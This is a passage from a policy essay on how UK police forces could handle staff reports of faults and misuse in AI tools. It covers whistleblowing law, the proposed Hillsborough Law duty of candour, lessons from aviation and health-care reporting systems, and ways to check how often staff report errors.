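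The duty covers the conduct of colleagues, so it applies if a detective tells a chatbot to exaggerate a victim's statement, but not if the software drops a word. The same standards also require officers to follow force policies, so a force could create a duty to report faults by putting one in its AI policy. It should probably limit that duty to serious errors, because an officer who faces discipline for failing to report trivial ones has a reason to claim not to have noticed them.

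These regulations don't cover police staff, such as typists and analysts, who work under employment contracts. The College of Policing's *Guidance for ethical and professional behaviour in policing* covers everyone in policing, including contractors and suppliers' employees who provide services to forces. But the College notes that its guidance isn't statutory and doesn't change anyone's terms of employment. In the Horizon case, the supplier's engineers knew about the faults first, so a force that wants a supplier's engineers to warn it about faults should say so in the contract.

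#### When a report about a tool counts as whistleblowing

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects almost all workers, including police officers and staff, if they suffer for raising certain concerns. The IOPC, the police complaints watchdog, says in its *Report line Frequently asked questions* that whistleblowers must reasonably believe what they say is substantially true, but they don't have to prove it. The Act covers concerns about possible crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, and attempts to cover up any of these.

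Serious faults in a tool can fit this list. A transcript that turns a denial into an admission could cause a miscarriage of justice, and domestic abuse risk scores that are too low could put someone in danger. A tool that discriminates may breach the force's legal obligations. A complaint that the software is slow does not fit the list. Nor does an officer's complaint that a supervisor criticised her for checking too carefully, which is a matter for the force's grievance procedure.

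An officer's legal protection also depends on the route she uses. The *Annex H whistleblowing guidance*, older guidance for police officers, states that a qualifying disclosure needs to meet no further criteria if it is made to the force or through another route authorised by the force's reporting policy. A force should therefore name its confidential contacts in that policy, including any outside the force. Otherwise an officer who takes a concern to the ethics committee's chair may later have to argue that the law protected her. Going to the press is much riskier because the legal tests are stricter.

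#### Outside bodies

The IOPC runs a line for police whistleblowers. It asks callers to put their report in writing, with adjustments for those who can't, and it assesses anonymous reports. It passes the information to the force only with the reporter's written consent or, exceptionally, where the public interest requires it. An officer who later goes to an employment tribunal can use the IOPC's record of the disclosure, but the tribunal decides whether the law protected it.

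The IOPC is poorly placed to deal with a faulty tool. It has to record disclosures, but whistleblowing law gives it no extra powers to act on them. It can act only on complaints, conduct matters, and deaths or serious injuries, as the Police Reform Act 2002 defines them. Officers generally can't make a formal complaint about their own force under that Act. If a risk score is biased but nobody has misbehaved, the IOPC may do no more than record the concern.

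The Information Commissioner's Office is the better choice for reporting an unlawful use of personal data, and it also takes disclosures from whistleblowers. It can audit or reprimand a force without showing that any individual officer did wrong. There is no obvious outside body to tell when a summariser keeps leaving out important facts, so the internal route matters most for that kind of fault.

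### What the duty of candour would add

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law, would require public authorities to adopt a code of ethical conduct. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) include police forces among those authorities. Each code would have to explain how staff can report suspected breaches and make protected disclosures, and how outsiders can complain. A force could also use its code to tell staff where to report AI concerns, though the Bill wouldn't require a reporting button or a deadline.

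The Bill's duty of candour would apply to dealings with inquiries and inquests, so it would not oblige an officer to report a fault as soon as she finds it. Once there was an inquiry, the force would have to tell it that it held relevant information. When directed, the force would also have to provide that information, point out anything particularly significant and correct its own mistakes. Anyone who deliberately obstructed an inquiry by failing in this duty could go to prison for up to two years. If a faulty triage score had contributed to a death, the force would find it very hard to justify holding back a log of warnings it had dismissed.

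Suppliers could have the same duty if they had a direct contract with the authority and their service had a significant impact on the public. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a company whose defective software harms people in an event like the Horizon scandal. The MP Valerie Vaz says in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* that the government also plans to extend the duty to police misconduct investigations.

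None of this is law yet. On 26 November 2026, the current text on UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page was still a House of Lords version from 21 October. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the Bill is expected to receive Royal Assent before the end of the parliamentary session if it completes its remaining stages.

### Whether staff speak up

Staff may keep quiet even when the law protects them. Most of the evidence on speaking up in the police is about reporting colleagues, and it is not encouraging. Louise Casey's 2023 review of the Metropolitan Police found that a culture of not speaking up was so ingrained that staff were reluctant to be candid even when senior officers asked for their views. People may be more willing to criticise software than a colleague. But in the Maccabi Tel Aviv case, someone told the inspectors about Copilot and nobody told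 the chief constable, which suggests that an external reporting route can work when the internal one doesn't.

The College of Policing's *Psychological safety in policing*, an article based on research in one force, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that people in a team can take risks with each other. In policing this includes raising concerns and disclosing mistakes without fear of ridicule or repercussion. Staff who report a problem with an AI tool often do both at once. If an officer approves a transcript and later finds a reversed answer in it, reporting the tool's error also means admitting that she missed it.

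Some users may not recognise a fault as something to report. Avon and Somerset Police said in a freedom of information response that none of its generative AI training had been mandatory, and that it did not record how many people completed it. The force relies on an acceptable use policy and guidance to set out what it expects of users.

#### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

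The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

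The system has collected more than two million reports, and its alerts have led to changes in procedures and equipment. It is hard to tell how many accidents it prevented, because aircraft, radar and training also improved over the same decades. But the system shows that many professionals will report their own mistakes if the recipient can't discipline them and reporting gives them some protection. A police force could make a similar promise to officers who report an honest mistake with an AI tool within ten days. It shouldn't extend the promise to anyone who misused the tool deliberately.

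#### Health care

Even a busy reporting system can miss most incidents. In a 2007 study in the *BMJ*, Sari and colleagues compared staff reports with the case notes for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. They found 324 safety incidents across the two sources, of which staff had reported 54 (17%). According to the case notes, incidents had harmed patients in 110 admissions, and staff had reported only six of those.

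The reports were still useful, because they described 21 incidents that did not appear in the review of the notes. But a hospital that relied on reports alone would have badly underestimated the harm. The 17% comes from an old study of one hospital, so it wouldn't carry over to a police force, but a force could use the same method by marking random transcripts and checking which of the errors it finds had already been reported.

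### What force policies offer now

Some forces already have parts of a suitable route for raising concerns. North Yorkshire Police's *Confidential Reporting & Whistleblowing Procedure* sets out how people can report breaches of professional standards "in a supportive and confidential environment". It covers officers, staff, volunteers and partners. It would suit an officer who suspects a colleague of misusing a chatbot. But a tool can produce a wrong domestic abuse score without anyone breaching those standards, and an officer who found one could reasonably decide that the procedure didn't apply.

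The AI policy that Surrey Police and Sussex Police share has the same gap. A force could fill it with one paragraph in each tool's policy entry:

> Use the button beside the output to report a fault. If someone may be in danger, also ring the duty inspector. Report misuse to professional standards, or in confidence to the chair of the ethics committee. You can report a concern without proving it, and you will not face discipline for an honest mistake that you report within ten days.

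### How to read the number of reports

A transcription tool can give different staff opposite reasons to distort what they report. Typists who fear for their jobs may exaggerate its faults, and participants in the workshop by Ogbonna and colleagues had the same worry about evaluators. Detectives who get home earlier because of the tool may keep quiet about its faults in case they lose it.

Staff who have a motive to exaggerate may still be reporting real faults. The Post Office thought it knew why its callers were complaining, and it was wrong about many of them. The force can test the reports by giving an independent marker 30 transcripts that typists have reported and 30 unreported ones from the same weeks, without saying which are which. If the marker finds grave errors in 24 of the reported transcripts and one of the others, the typists are reporting real faults. If the marker finds grave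 errors in four of the reported transcripts and three of the others, the typists' reports are little better than random. The typists may be exaggerating, or they may have misunderstood what counts as a grave error. For risk scores, the marker would have to grade the risk in the original reports independently.

Failures to report are harder to test because there is no report to assess, but planted errors can also help here. Suppose officers correct 48 of the 60 errors that the force plants in a quarter, but use the button to report only six of those 48. They are reporting about one in eight of the errors they notice, so if they also sent three reports of real grave errors, they probably noticed about 24. This estimate is rough, since six out of 48 is consistent with a true reporting rate between about 5% and 25%, but it is far better than assuming they noticed only three.

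Making reports less trouble for the staff who send them should also encourage more of them to speak up. Detectives will be more willing to report a fault if they know that one report doesn't automatically switch off the tool, and that the force has enough typists if the tool is switched off.

The number of reports means little until the force compares it with a random sample of outputs:

| | The sample contains few errors | The sample contains many errors |
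|---|---|---|
| **Few reports** | The tool is probably working well | Staff don't notice the errors, or don't trust the route |
| **Many reports** | Staff are reporting trivial or imagined faults, or the sample misses the difficult cases | The tool needs attention, and the route is working |

A rise in reports after the force improves its feedback may be good news, because staff may now think reporting is worth the trouble. To tell whether the tool has got worse, the force should check whether errors in the random sample have also risen. NASA likewise warns against using its voluntary reports to estimate how often a problem occurs.

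Comparisons between teams need even more caution. At the rates in these examples, a team that handles 100 transcripts a month would notice one or two grave errors and report one about every five months, so a month without reports is normal. After two years without any, a supervisor should review some of the recordings with the team.
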